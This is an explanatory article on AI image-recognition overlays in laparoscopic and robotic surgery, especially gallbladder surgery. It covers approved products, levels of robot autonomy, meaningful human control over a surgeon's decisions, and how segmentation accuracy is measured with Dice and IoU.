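# AI decision support in robotic surgery and the surgeon's control of the operation

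## What surgical robots and operating-room AI do

Decision support in surgery is software that gives the surgeon information or advice during an operation but does not move the instruments. Its most familiar form is an overlay, a patch of colour or an outline on the live video that marks a nerve, a vessel or a duct. The surgeon still controls the instruments, by hand or through a robot, and decides what to cut. Such software became possible because surgeons now do much of their abdominal, pelvic and chest work while looking at a screen, and a computer can analyse the video before it reaches the screen.

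### Keyhole surgery and teleoperation

In open surgery the surgeon makes a long cut and looks directly at the organs. In keyhole surgery the surgeon makes a few small cuts and passes an endoscope (a slender tube with a light and a camera) through one of them and long, thin instruments through the others. The surgeon then operates while watching the camera's picture on a monitor. Keyhole surgery in the abdomen is called laparoscopy. Patients usually recover faster than after open surgery, but the surgeon loses most of the sense of touch and sees only what is in front of the camera.

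A surgeon using a surgical robot moves hand controls at a console, and motors make the instrument tips repeat the movement inside the patient. This is called teleoperation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the usual parts in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*: the console, where the surgeon sits and sees the operation in three dimensions; a bedside cart, whose three or four jointed arms carry the endoscope and the instruments; and a separate cart for equipment such as the light source. The robot can make the tips move less than the surgeon's hands. A Japanese approval summary carried by Jiho gives reductions of 2:1, 3:1 and 5:1 for the da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive. At 5:1, five centimetres of hand movement become one centimetre at the tip.

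The common soft-tissue robots copy the surgeon's hand movements and make no decisions. They do not recognise organs or plan cuts, and accidental movements of the controls can reach the patient as well as deliberate ones. The leaflet for the Japanese hinotori robot, *hinotori サージカルロボットシステム* (2020), published by Japan's device regulator, PMDA, forbids surgeons to let go of the hand controls before lifting their head from the viewer, because a stray movement could seriously injure the patient. The FDA says such a device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

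The surgeon still controls both the camera and the instruments on newer hardware such as the da Vinci 5. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the da Vinci 5 offers instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces, and that Intuitive claims it has more than 10,000 times the computing power of the earlier da Vinci Xi. ScoPilot, a function of Moon Surgical's Maestro system, is a partial exception because it steers the endoscope according to the movements of the surgeon's instruments. Medical Device Developments' *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro system* reports that the FDA has approved a plan under which the company may update ScoPilot. Robots that complete soft-tissue procedures by themselves remain in the laboratory. Engineers grade the steps between surgeon control and full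 autonomy as levels of autonomy.

### The two ducts

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must clip and cut the cystic duct and leave the main duct intact. The two ducts lie close together and can look much alike. If the gallbladder is inflamed, fat and swollen tissue can hide the place where they meet. The surgeon may then see only a short length of tube and have to decide whether it is the cystic duct or the main bile duct. Cutting the main duct by mistake can cause a bile leak or block the flow of bile from the liver, and the patient often needs a major operation to repair it.

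Errors of this kind seem to come much more from misperception than from poor technique. In *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) describe a 2003 analysis by Way and colleagues of 252 bile duct injuries. The primary cause was a visual illusion in 97% of them, with the surgeon mistaking the main duct for the cystic duct, and a failure of technical skill in 3%. Way's group worked backwards from operation records and had only 22 videotapes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that most of the injuries began with misperception.

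Surgeons already have a safeguard, the Critical View of Safety. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears away fat and fibrous tissue until only two structures, the cystic duct and cystic artery, can be seen entering the gallbladder. Professional guidelines recommend it, but in video audits cited by Mascagni and colleagues, surgeons properly achieved it in only 9% to 16% of operations.

The operation is also very common. The chief executive of the robot maker Distalmotion told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that surgeons perform about one million a year. The FDA has cleared the company's Dexter robot for it and, according to Medical Design Development's *CMR Surgical's Robot Earns FDA Clearance*, the Versius Plus as well. But a steadier instrument does little to help a surgeon who has misidentified the duct. Recognition software is meant to help surgeons identify it correctly.

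### From camera to screen

The software needs video but not a robot. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a white paper for the American society of endoscopic surgeons SAGES, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues also distinguish robotic systems, which contribute dexterity and control, from the algorithms, which analyse the picture. EIRL Surgery LC, a product for gallbladder operations that the Japanese company Lpixel developed with the endoscope maker Olympus, runs on a general-purpose Linux computer. Its official leaflet, PMDA's *医用画像解析ソフトウェア EIRL Surgery LC* (2026), recommends eight processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, a professional graphics card and a video capture card. The leaflet lists Olympus endoscopes and an Olympus video processor as compatible equipment, but no robot.

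To produce one frame of video, the camera's sensor captures light from the tissue, and the video processor turns the signal into a colour picture for the main monitor and the capture card. The computer receives the picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 1280 by 720, the lowest display resolution that the leaflet recommends, the grid has about 920,000 pixels. A neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, takes in this grid and typically returns scores for how strongly each pixel resembles each structure, such as the cystic duct or the main bile duct. The program colours the pixels that score high enough, lays the colour over the frame and sends the result to a screen before starting on the next frame.

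EIRL Surgery LC shows its overlay on a second screen and leaves the picture on the main monitor unaltered. The leaflet's instructions are to stop using the second screen and continue with the main one if the overlay looks wrong. The leaflet also warns that blood or smoke can spoil the picture, and that when processing slows down, the colour may land beside the structure it is meant to cover. Other products can show the overlay to a surgeon operating a robot. The leaflet for a pelvic surgery program, PMDA's *内視鏡手術支援プログラム SurVis-Pel* (2025), shows the same program connected to either a monitor or the surgeon's console, so the robot only provides another display.

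Mascagni and colleagues describe the usual method for teaching the network to tell one pale tube from another, which is supervised learning. Experts go through recorded operations and mark where the duct lies on many frames. The network starts with adjustable values that make its guesses worthless. For each marked frame, a training program compares the region the network picked out with the region the expert drew, and computes a "loss", a single number that grows as the two diverge. The program then works out whether to raise or lower each value slightly to reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on other frames many thousands of times. The final values reproduce the experts' outlines fairly well, and may also do so for patients who were not in the training video. They contain no rule about ducts that a surgeon could read and check. Expert marking is usually the most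 expensive part of the work, and experts disagree, so developers also train networks on unmarked video first, to learn general features, and then on a smaller marked set. They then have to test the network on video held back from training, ideally from other hospitals.

EIRL Surgery LC also recognises the stage of the operation and uses this to time its display. The overlay appears when the program detects that the surgeon has begun to lift the gallbladder, and disappears once the cystic duct is clearly exposed. When the program detects that the surgeon is moving on to the clips, it displays a message to check the anatomy a final time, and then the analysis ends. The colour therefore helps the surgeon choose where to start dissecting, but it is gone by the time the duct is clipped. According to the leaflet, the approved use excludes patients with severe inflammation, gallbladder cancer or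 abnormally placed bile ducts. Surgeons most need to know which duct is in view when the gallbladder is badly inflamed.

### What has reached patients by late 2026

Most of this field is still research. Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, reviewed 55 publications and found that AI for use during operations was less common than AI for planning them. Only eight were primary studies, so the review is a better guide to what people write about than to what hospitals do. Documents from regulators and manufacturers give a more reliable picture, which varies considerably by type of AI output.

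**Structure labels** have approval in Japan, where the regulator has a separate product class for them. PMDA's *主たる一般的名称 手術用画像認識支援プログラム* lists four products in that class. The earliest, Eureka α, was approved on 12 April 2024, according to its maker, Anaut (2024). It colours connective tissue, the loose material between organs through which surgeons prefer to cut. Jmees (2024) announced approval on 2 August 2024 for SurVis-Hys, a program for removal of the womb. Its overlay colours the ureter (the tube from kidney to bladder) light green and the bladder light blue (PMDA, *内視鏡手術支援プログラム SurVis-Hys*, 2024). Jmees's SurVis-Pel marks the ureter, a nerve and two large blood vessels while surgeons remove lymph nodes from the pelvis. The fourth product, EIRL Surgery LC, was approved in February 2026.

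Approval has come before wide use. *骨盤内腫瘍の内視鏡外科手術における術中リアルタイムAIナビゲーションの開発・事業化* (2025), from Japan's medical research agency AMED, reports clinical use of SurVis-Hys at several hospitals. Washinmura's *Approval Granted for 'EIRL Surgery LC', an AI System Supporting Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) reports that Lpixel is only now moving on to evaluate its program in Japanese hospitals.

The performance figures in the EIRL leaflet are modest. Twelve doctors marked the structures on 44 recorded operations, with and without the overlay. Six held a Japanese qualification in endoscopic surgery, and the other six had led between 10 and 49 operations. For the cystic duct, the centre of the doctor's marking fell inside the reference region in 79.5% of readings with the overlay and 76.1% without, a difference of 18 readings in 528. For the main bile duct, overlap with the reference rose by 0.02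 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was statistically significant but small. Even with the overlay, about one marking of the cystic duct in five missed, although the doctors were watching recordings and did not have to manage bleeding or operate on a patient.

The labels are even newer outside Japan. LBC's *New AI tool which colour-codes the human body during surgery* reports that surgeons at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, have used the Eureka system in a bowel resection, its first use in the UK and its first in surgery outside Japan. Jmees has yet to apply to the FDA. In January 2026 it was still setting up the collection of American surgical video to build a US version, according to AMED's *鏡視下子宮全摘術における手術支援プログラムのアップデートと米国展開に関する研究* (2026). Joint surgery is further along in the United States. In July the FDA authorised a system that lays a 3D model, built from the patient's scan, over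 live keyhole video of the knee, as Becker's Spine Review's *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* reports. That is an easier problem because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation.

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, sorted 39 reports on AI for gallbladder surgery by readiness for clinical use. Twenty-four had gone no further than offline or internal tests. Eight had tested a model on later patients or at other hospitals, six had shown that it could run during real operations, and one had followed a system after deployment. None of the reports showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

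**Software that recognizes the phase of an operation** is used on patients in Japan as part of EIRL Surgery LC, where it switches the overlay on and off. It is less established as a standalone tool. Surgeons in Belgium have used an assistant from the company Mantyx that detects the current phase, displays the relevant scans and estimates the time remaining. The assistant needs further validation and certification before wider use, according to Gündem Kıbrıs' *Belçika’da ameliyatta ses kontrollü yapay zeka asistanı kullanıldı*.

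**Instrument alerts** have FDA clearance in one narrow form. Medtronic's *How AI is changing the way your doctor performs surgery* (2026) describes a notice that appears when certain instruments leave the camera's view during an operation with the company's Hugo robot. The FDA cleared Hugo for urological operations in December 2025, and Medtronic applied in June 2026 to extend the clearance to general surgery, as HospiMedica's *AI Surgical Platform Enables Real-Time Intraoperative Decision Support* (2026) reports. When that report appeared in July, Hugo was not yet cleared for gallbladder removal in the United States.

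**Tissue blood supply** is visible to surgeons through cleared equipment that need not contain any AI. The surgical team injects a dye that glows under near-infrared light, and the surgeon judges from the glow where blood is flowing. The FDA cleared an Olympus camera system on 12 November 2025 (FDA, 2025), and Olympus launched it in the United States in March 2026 with dye imaging among its features (Olympus, 2026). Surgeons first used an AI mode for bowel surgery on ActivSight, a rival system, in December 2022, and MassDevice reported the next month that a clinical study was under way.

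**Skill feedback** comes after the operation. Medtronic's Touch Surgery software records the video, removes details that identify the patient and analyses the rest with 17 algorithms, so that surgeons can compare their work with that of others. The wider Touch Surgery system runs in more than 1,500 operating rooms, according to HospiMedica, and Medtronic says the system is "not intended to direct surgery". Software that uses a surgeon's technique to predict patient outcomes is at the research stage. Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* describes a system that predicted recovery from prostate surgery as well as human experts' annotations did. Mascagni and colleagues judge that automated skill scores are beginning to supplement human raters but do not yet replace them.

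## What it means for the surgeon to be in control

A surgeon who uses recognition software still holds the instruments, but being "in control" can mean four different things. Control of movement means that the instruments go where the surgeon moves them and stop when the surgeon stops. Authority to decide, or surgeon authority, is the right and the practical ability to choose what happens to the patient, which includes rejecting a machine's advice. Knowledge is a correct picture of the anatomy at the instrument tip and some idea of how far to trust whatever helped form that picture. Responsibility means having to answer for the result to the patient and sometimes to a court.

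In most operations one person has control of movement, authority, knowledge and responsibility, so there is no need to distinguish them. In gallbladder surgery, however, a surgeon might expose a short length of tube beside an inflamed gallbladder that the overlay colours as the cystic duct but that is really the main bile duct. The surgeon clips and cuts it. The surgeon has full control of movement, since each clip closes exactly where it was aimed. The surgeon also has formal authority, because nobody forced the cut and the surgeon could have stopped, but part of that authority is lost in substance because the surgeon had decided to cut a different duct. The surgeon does not know which duct is being cut. Responsibility is harder to assign because the misidentification came partly from the people who built and tested the software.

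Surgeons could be held responsible for injuries they did not understand long before computers entered the operating room. Way's group, as already described, traced nearly all the bile duct injuries it studied to a visual illusion. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies of the Right Hepatic Sectoral Ducts* notes from the same analysis that surgeons who noticed something irregular still did not correct their course. *Cholec80-CVS*, which presents an open dataset for training software to check the Critical View of Safety, adds that in most of the injuries the surgeons did not know what the problem was. They may still have to answer for the injury. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of legal claims, found that poor performance during the operation was the most common ground for a claim and the one that surgeons were less likely to defend successfully, although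 the review attributes many of these errors to misperception and not to negligence. With software, more people can contribute to the misperception.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually approach the question by asking how much of the work the robot does. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021) sorted the research on surgical robots into the first five levels, because they found no relevant example of the sixth. The table follows their definitions.

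| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot copies the surgeon's movements, perhaps on a smaller scale | Ordinary teleoperated keyhole surgery |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon moves the instrument throughout, while the robot guides or resists it | A motion limit that keeps the tool within bounds during a knee replacement |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon specifies one task and the robot carries it out under supervision | A water jet that removes prostate tissue inside an outline the surgeon has drawn on an ultrasound image |
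| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot works out how to do a task, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot executes and adjusts it | A robot that plans its stitches from camera images and then sews; researchers have tested one on ex vivo bowel (outside a living body) and in an anaesthetised pig |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot plans and performs a series of tasks while the surgeon supervises | A robot that found a hidden "tumour" in artificial tissue by touch, cut it out and glued the wound, with success in half the trials |
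| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs the entire operation without a human | None |

The surgeon's control changes most between Level 1 and Level 2, when it goes from continuous to discrete. From Level 2, the surgeon starts the task, watches, and intervenes if something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues still consider the physician "in control to a significant extent" up to Level 4. They argue that the robot is essentially doing what the physician commands, and that only the amount of detail left to the robot varies.

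*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this scale to grade the robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. The team collected records from two FDA clearance routes, one for devices equivalent to something already on the market and one for devices without a predecessor, and from the agency's register of device identifiers. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. The team read 6,445 documents and grouped those that described versions of the same machine, which left 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data.

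The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for hip and knee implants, take prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a later review, repeats the 6% and gives suturing as an example of what such robots do, but none of the three does any suturing. The 86% is also easy to misread because the groups define Level 0 differently. Yang's and Attanasio's groups put plain teleoperation at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues reserve that level for equipment with no robot, so they put the da Vinci at Level 1. Their 42 Level 1 robots therefore include some that only copy the surgeon's hand movements and others that guide or resist them.

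Authors disagree even more about robots that mill bone to a plan the surgeon has approved. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) puts one such machine, ROBODOC, at Level 2. Lee's group puts a bone-milling robot at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper on the operating room of the future, calls the same kind of work Level 4. A robot's level therefore means little unless the reader knows whose definition is being used.

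### What the scale leaves out

Even with agreed definitions, the scale would not settle whether a surgeon using an overlay is in control. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists the four functions that an international technical report on medical equipment uses to describe autonomy: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. All four concern courses of action, but an option such as "clip this tube" presupposes that somebody has already decided what the tube is. One surgeon may identify the cystic duct unaided and another may rely on a coloured patch to identify it. If both then generate, select, execute and monitor the clipping in the same way, the scale does not record the difference between them.

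Overlays also fit poorly into the levels of autonomy. Attanasio and colleagues class them as "passive assistance" at Level 1, so adding one to a Level 0 robot raises the robot to that level. Lee's group left out software that was not meant for use with a robot, so a program such as EIRL Surgery LC, which runs beside an ordinary endoscope, would get no grade. The grade does not depend on accuracy under either convention. An overlay that marks the wrong duct in one patient in five gets the same grade as one that does so in one patient in a thousand, although the difference matters greatly to the patient. Lee and colleagues concede that levels of autonomy are not a complete classification of risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

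Yang and colleagues expected that as robots took over manual work, specialists would concentrate on diagnosis and decision-making, and that their manual skill might decline. So far, recognition software has instead taken on part of the work of identifying anatomy and left the manual work to the surgeon.

### The argument that advice leaves control untouched

The usual defence of decision support avoids the scale and goes roughly like this:

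1. The software only gives information. It does not move an instrument.
2. The surgeon can ignore the information.
3. Therefore the surgeon is in control of the operation.

The reasoning is familiar from teleoperation. According to Attanasio and colleagues, Intuitive has been able to claim that responsibility lies entirely with the surgeon unless there is a technical failure, because the machine makes no decisions. This is at least plausible for a robot that only copies hand movements. The question is whether it also holds for software that contributes to what the surgeon believes.

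Premise 1 is true of movement, but the word "only" is a problem because giving information about a crowded scene means selecting from it. An overlay makes some tissue more conspicuous than the rest, and the developers decide in advance which structures it can colour. SurVis-Hys, for example, colours the ureter and the bladder. A surgeon who watches the green line of the ureter has less attention for a vessel beside it that the program was never built to mark. The developers' choice of when an overlay appears also affects which stages of the operation it directs the surgeon's attention to a structure in. How often surgeons are misled in this way is a question for experiments on over-trust, but the argument requires only that advice can change what a surgeon notices before they consciously decide whether to accept it.

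Premise 2 is true in the sense that nothing physically prevents the surgeon from disregarding a coloured overlay. Whether the surgeon can do so in practice depends on the circumstances, including how much time is available. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss robots that may correct the surgeon's movements, and they insist that an option to override is effective only if the surgeon has enough time and information to form a considered judgment. An overlay is less forceful than such a correction, but the same condition applies. A surgeon dealing with sudden bleeding may have only a few seconds to decide whether a label is right.

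The surgeon also needs evidence that does not come from the software. If the colour is the only reason to think that the tube is the cystic duct, the surgeon has nothing to check it against. Gallbladder surgery does offer independent evidence. *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists landmarks such as the neck of the gallbladder and a nearby lymph node, careful dissection to the Critical View of Safety, and an X-ray of the bile ducts during the operation. Most of these take effort. Inflammation can also hide the landmarks while making the label less reliable, so the surgeon can be most dependent on the software in the cases where it is least reliable.

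Finally, rejecting advice takes skill, such as the ability to recognise that the coloured tube is too wide or runs in the wrong direction. An expert may see this at once but has less need of the label. Similarly, Ficuciello and colleagues write that robots could let less experienced surgeons join tiny vessels, but that supervising the robots properly may require expertise these surgeons lack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, which is about cars, lists much the same obstacles for anyone in charge of an automated system: limited knowledge, little time and bias from how the system presents its information.

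Premise 2 is therefore a matter of degree. Even if both premises were wholly true, the conclusion would follow only if "in control" meant no more than controlling movement and having a formal right to refuse. Both premises can be true of a surgeon who doesn't know which duct is which and cuts the main bile duct because of a wrong label.

A defender can reply that the same objection would apply to textbooks that teach surgeons what to look for, scans that show them where to expect it, and an assistant who points at the screen and says "that's the duct". Nobody concludes that surgeons lose control by relying on these. The reply is at least right that no surgeon sees anatomy without expectations, and that expectations learned from ordinary sources can mislead. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies of the Right Hepatic Sectoral Ducts*, one of the two structures that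 surgeons most often mistake for the cystic duct is a right hepatic duct in an unusual position, and a textbook drawing of normal anatomy offers little protection against that mistake. Advice from a machine is therefore not objectionable simply because it shapes perception. Surgeons who use it should be compared with the imperfect surgeons of today, and a good overlay might well leave them knowing more.

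The analogy between an overlay and a textbook, scan or assistant is limited. A textbook shows typical anatomy, which the surgeon must match to the patient. A scan shows the patient's own anatomy, but it stays on a separate display unless somebody aligns it with the video, so the surgeon still has to identify the structures. An overlay places a finished identification on the tissue at the moment of cutting. The assistant is the closest parallel, since pointing at the screen also identifies a structure on the spot. But the surgeon can ask the assistant for reasons, can hear hesitation in the answer, and has probably worked with the same person before. A patch of colour comes with no reasons, and if it looks equally solid whether the network's scores were high or barely sufficient, it gives no sign of uncertainty either. A weakness in a program also affects every hospital that runs the same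 version, whereas one assistant's bad habit affects only one team's patients. These differences do not show that software is worse than an assistant, but the ordinary checks on an assistant's advice are missing, so designers and hospitals have to supply others.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers have met this problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a human can be present, and even press the button, without controlling much. Ficuciello and colleagues quote the campaign group Article 36, which gave the example of a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. The demand for "meaningful" human control was meant to rule this out, but it did not specify what makes control meaningful.

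Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account of control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when it results from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia may stop someone from responding to good reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision process to include equipment as well as the person's mind. In an operation with an overlay, the process would consist of the surgeon, the software and the screen, and it has to meet two conditions.

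The tracking condition requires this whole arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The surgeon's reason is to cut the cystic duct and spare the main one. To spell out what responding to facts involves, the authors borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to a duct label, it gives two tests:

- If the tube were not the cystic duct, the program would not label it as the cystic duct.
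- If the tube were the cystic duct, the program would label it so, and would still do so in other patients, in other light and from other angles.

A correct label is not enough to pass, because a program can be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies very well but relied on the snow behind the wolves. A duct network might similarly rely on the position of a grasping instrument. It would then do well on typical recordings but fail when a surgeon held the gallbladder differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such systems work with probabilities, and they ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose at hand, but they do not say where it lies. A miss in about one marking in five, as in the test of EIRL Surgery LC, could be acceptable for a hint about where to begin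 dissecting, but not for deciding where to put a clip.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that this same person understand that others can rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail to meet this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that its users will deal with them, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. In surgery, an engineer might know that the network does badly on inflamed tissue while the surgeon does not.

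Their discussion of pilots indicates how much one can ask of the surgeon. A pilot ought to check the aircraft before flying it, and one who skips a possible check may be to blame for an accident that was unavoidable by the time it happened. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the blame may pass to that person. Designers, in turn, have a duty to build the system so that the user can check it. A surgeon can read in the leaflet which patients a program's approval excludes, but cannot inspect millions of adjustable values in a network. Personal experience is a poor substitute because the injuries that matter most are rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* puts major bile duct injury at about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations, so a surgeon could use an overlay for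 years and learn almost nothing about whether it prevents such injuries or causes them.

Ficuciello and colleagues applied meaningful human control to surgical robots by asking what supervision each level of autonomy requires, though they did not name the tracking and tracing conditions. They consider teleoperation at Level 0 to be under meaningful control by design, because the surgeon can see whether the instrument moves as intended. At Level 1, the surgeon must be able to override the robot's corrections, and must check more often if the robot has learned on its own where the forbidden regions lie. At Level 2, the surgeon must watch more closely when the robot works on soft tissue than on bone, because soft tissue moves less predictably. At Level 3, the surgeon must understand the reasons for the robot's plan, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time.

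Ficuciello and colleagues' verdict on Level 0 holds for movement, but it assumes that the surgeon is aiming at the right structure. Once an overlay helps the surgeon decide where to aim, their requirements for Level 3 fit better, even if the robot is still purely teleoperated. As at Level 3, the surgeon receives a proposal about this patient from a machine and needs grounds for accepting it. Ficuciello and colleagues also want training to counteract surgeons' tendency to trust a robot over their own judgment, and this applies equally to an overlay's coloured labels.

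*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law. Strictly requiring human approval might also harm some patients. The 2019 paper suggests that in sudden severe bleeding a robot might one day act faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024), in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, still see a possible conflict between preserving control and doing the best for the patient. The two conditions are thus of limited use as a pass-or-fail test for products, but they are more helpful for finding out what failed in a particular error.

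### Three errors at the bile duct

In the first case, the network wrongly colours the main bile duct as the cystic duct, and the surgeon follows the label and clips it. Tracking has failed, because the display would have looked the same if the tube had really been the cystic duct. But the network alone did not cause the injury. If the surgeon had still obtained the Critical View of Safety, whatever the colour suggested, the arrangement as a whole would probably have caught the mistake. Hospitals can therefore restore some control without improving the software, by making this independent check compulsory. They can also limit the program to patients in whom it works, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. In surgery this has a serious drawback, because the patients left out are often the ones with the most confusing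 anatomy.

Tracing an error to a person depends on what each person knew about the program. If the surgeon knew that it was unsuitable for severe inflammation and used it anyway, the error traces to that choice, as a drunk driver's accident traces to the drinking. If the maker knew of the weakness and did not disclose it, the error traces to the maker. If the maker disclosed it in a document that the surgeon never understood, there may be nobody who both understood the program's limits and felt responsible for this use of it. A court may still assign liability, but that does not establish that anyone had meaningful control.

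The positions are reversed when the surgeon rejects a correct warning. The program marks the tube as the main bile duct, but the surgeon is convinced that it is the cystic duct and cuts it. The surgeon's authority is fully intact here, and it allows the injury to happen. The software tracked the anatomy, but the surgeon and software together did not, because the correct information had no effect on the cut. Way's finding that surgeons noticed irregularities and carried on makes this case realistic. Tracing is easier to satisfy, provided that the surgeon knew how reliable such warnings are. Yet the surgeon was not necessarily careless. If the program had raised ten false alarms that morning, disregarding the eleventh warning was reasonable, and part of the fault lies with whoever set the threshold for warnings. Surgeons should still keep the power to refuse the program's advice, because it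 is also their protection against a wrong label.

The silent miss is the hardest of the three for the argument that advice leaves control untouched. Suppose that a right hepatic duct runs in an unusual place, the network does not recognise it, and the surgeon cuts through it in uncoloured tissue. Under Premise 2, the surgeon can ignore the information, but here there was none to ignore. Nothing on the screen distinguishes "there is no duct here" from "the program has not found one". Tracking fails without giving the surgeon any occasion to exercise authority. The remaining safeguard is for the surgeon to know beforehand which structures the program can mark, in which patients it tends to miss them, and that it has not declared uncoloured tissue safe. If the maker has measured the misses and the surgeon has understood the figures, the decision to rely on the display can at least be traced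 to a person. If nobody has measured them, the surgeon still has complete control of the instrument but cannot know how far to rely on the absence of colour.

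## Recognising vessels, nerves and ducts in live video

Researchers usually measure an overlay's errors by having an expert outline a structure on a still frame, then using a formula to compare that outline with the region the program colours on the same frame. Nerves, ducts and small vessels mostly score much lower than whole organs. Part of the gap comes from real errors by the programs, and part from the formula's arithmetic and the experts' outlines, which are less certain than they look.

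### From an outline to a coloured patch

In this task, which engineers call segmentation, the program assigns each pixel of a frame to a structure, such as "ureter" or "artery", or to the background. Developers first choose the frames the program will learn from. For the gallbladder program in a 2026 pilot study, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, an expert surgeon took 5 to 25 images from each of 73 videos, at least ten seconds apart, and left out any that were blurred, misted or distorted by water droplets. Two surgeons then traced the structures independently, and an expert checked the tracings. Each tracing becomes a mask, a second image of the same size in which every pixel carries a label instead of a colour.

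A network trained on these masks returns scores for each pixel, which the program then turns into an outline. A pixel at the edge of a ureter might score 0.55 for "ureter", 0.40 for "background" and 0.05 for "artery". The program can assign the pixel the highest-scoring label, or it can colour the pixel only if the ureter score passes a threshold set by the developers. A threshold of 0.3 makes the coloured line longer and thicker, so that it covers some of the fat beside the ureter, while a threshold of 0.7 shrinks the line and may break it into pieces. Two products built on the same network can therefore miss different amounts of the ureter.

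Some programs draw a rectangle round the structure instead. Rectangles are quicker to mark, but the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* points out that they suit surgical anatomy poorly, because structures have complicated shapes and blend into their surroundings. If a ureter crosses the picture diagonally, most of the rectangle around it contains something else.

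### Two measures of overlap

To score a mask, researchers count three kinds of pixel. True positives (TP) are pixels that both the program and the expert marked. False positives (FP) are those that only the program marked, and false negatives (FN) are those that only the expert marked. The two standard scores are:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", the area that both marked divided by the area that either marked. Both scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and for a single image each determines the other:

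Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.5 is equivalent to a Dice score (also called F1) of 0.67, so readers need to know which of the two a paper reports.

Suppose that a vessel is 3 mm wide and the program marks a strip of the right width, but 1 mm to one side. Across the vessel, 2 mm overlap, 1 mm is falsely coloured and 1 mm is missed. Dice is 4/6, or 0.67, and IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. If the program makes the same 1 mm error on an organ 30 mm wide, 29 mm overlap, so Dice is 58/60, about 0.97, and IoU is 29/31, about 0.94. For a strip of width *w* displaced by a smaller distance *d*, Dice equals 1 − *d*/*w*, so the same error lowers Dice ten times as much for the vessel as for the organ. A lower score for a nerve than for the liver therefore does not by itself mean that the program located the nerve less precisely.

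A program can give a correct answer even when its Dice score is low. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, a 2026 review, describes a Korean program that predicts where the bile duct forks in people donating part of their liver. On an independent test set, its clinical accuracy was 93.3%, although its Dice score was only 0.47. A patch of roughly the right size in the right place is enough to show a surgeon where the fork is.

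But a serious failure can produce the same low score. If a program marks a 1 mm wide nerve along its whole length with a band of the same width, 0.6 mm off centre, the IoU is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the program colours the first quarter of the nerve perfectly and leaves the rest blank. The first overlay would be a useful hint, but the second would leave three quarters of the nerve looking like tissue that the surgeon can cut.

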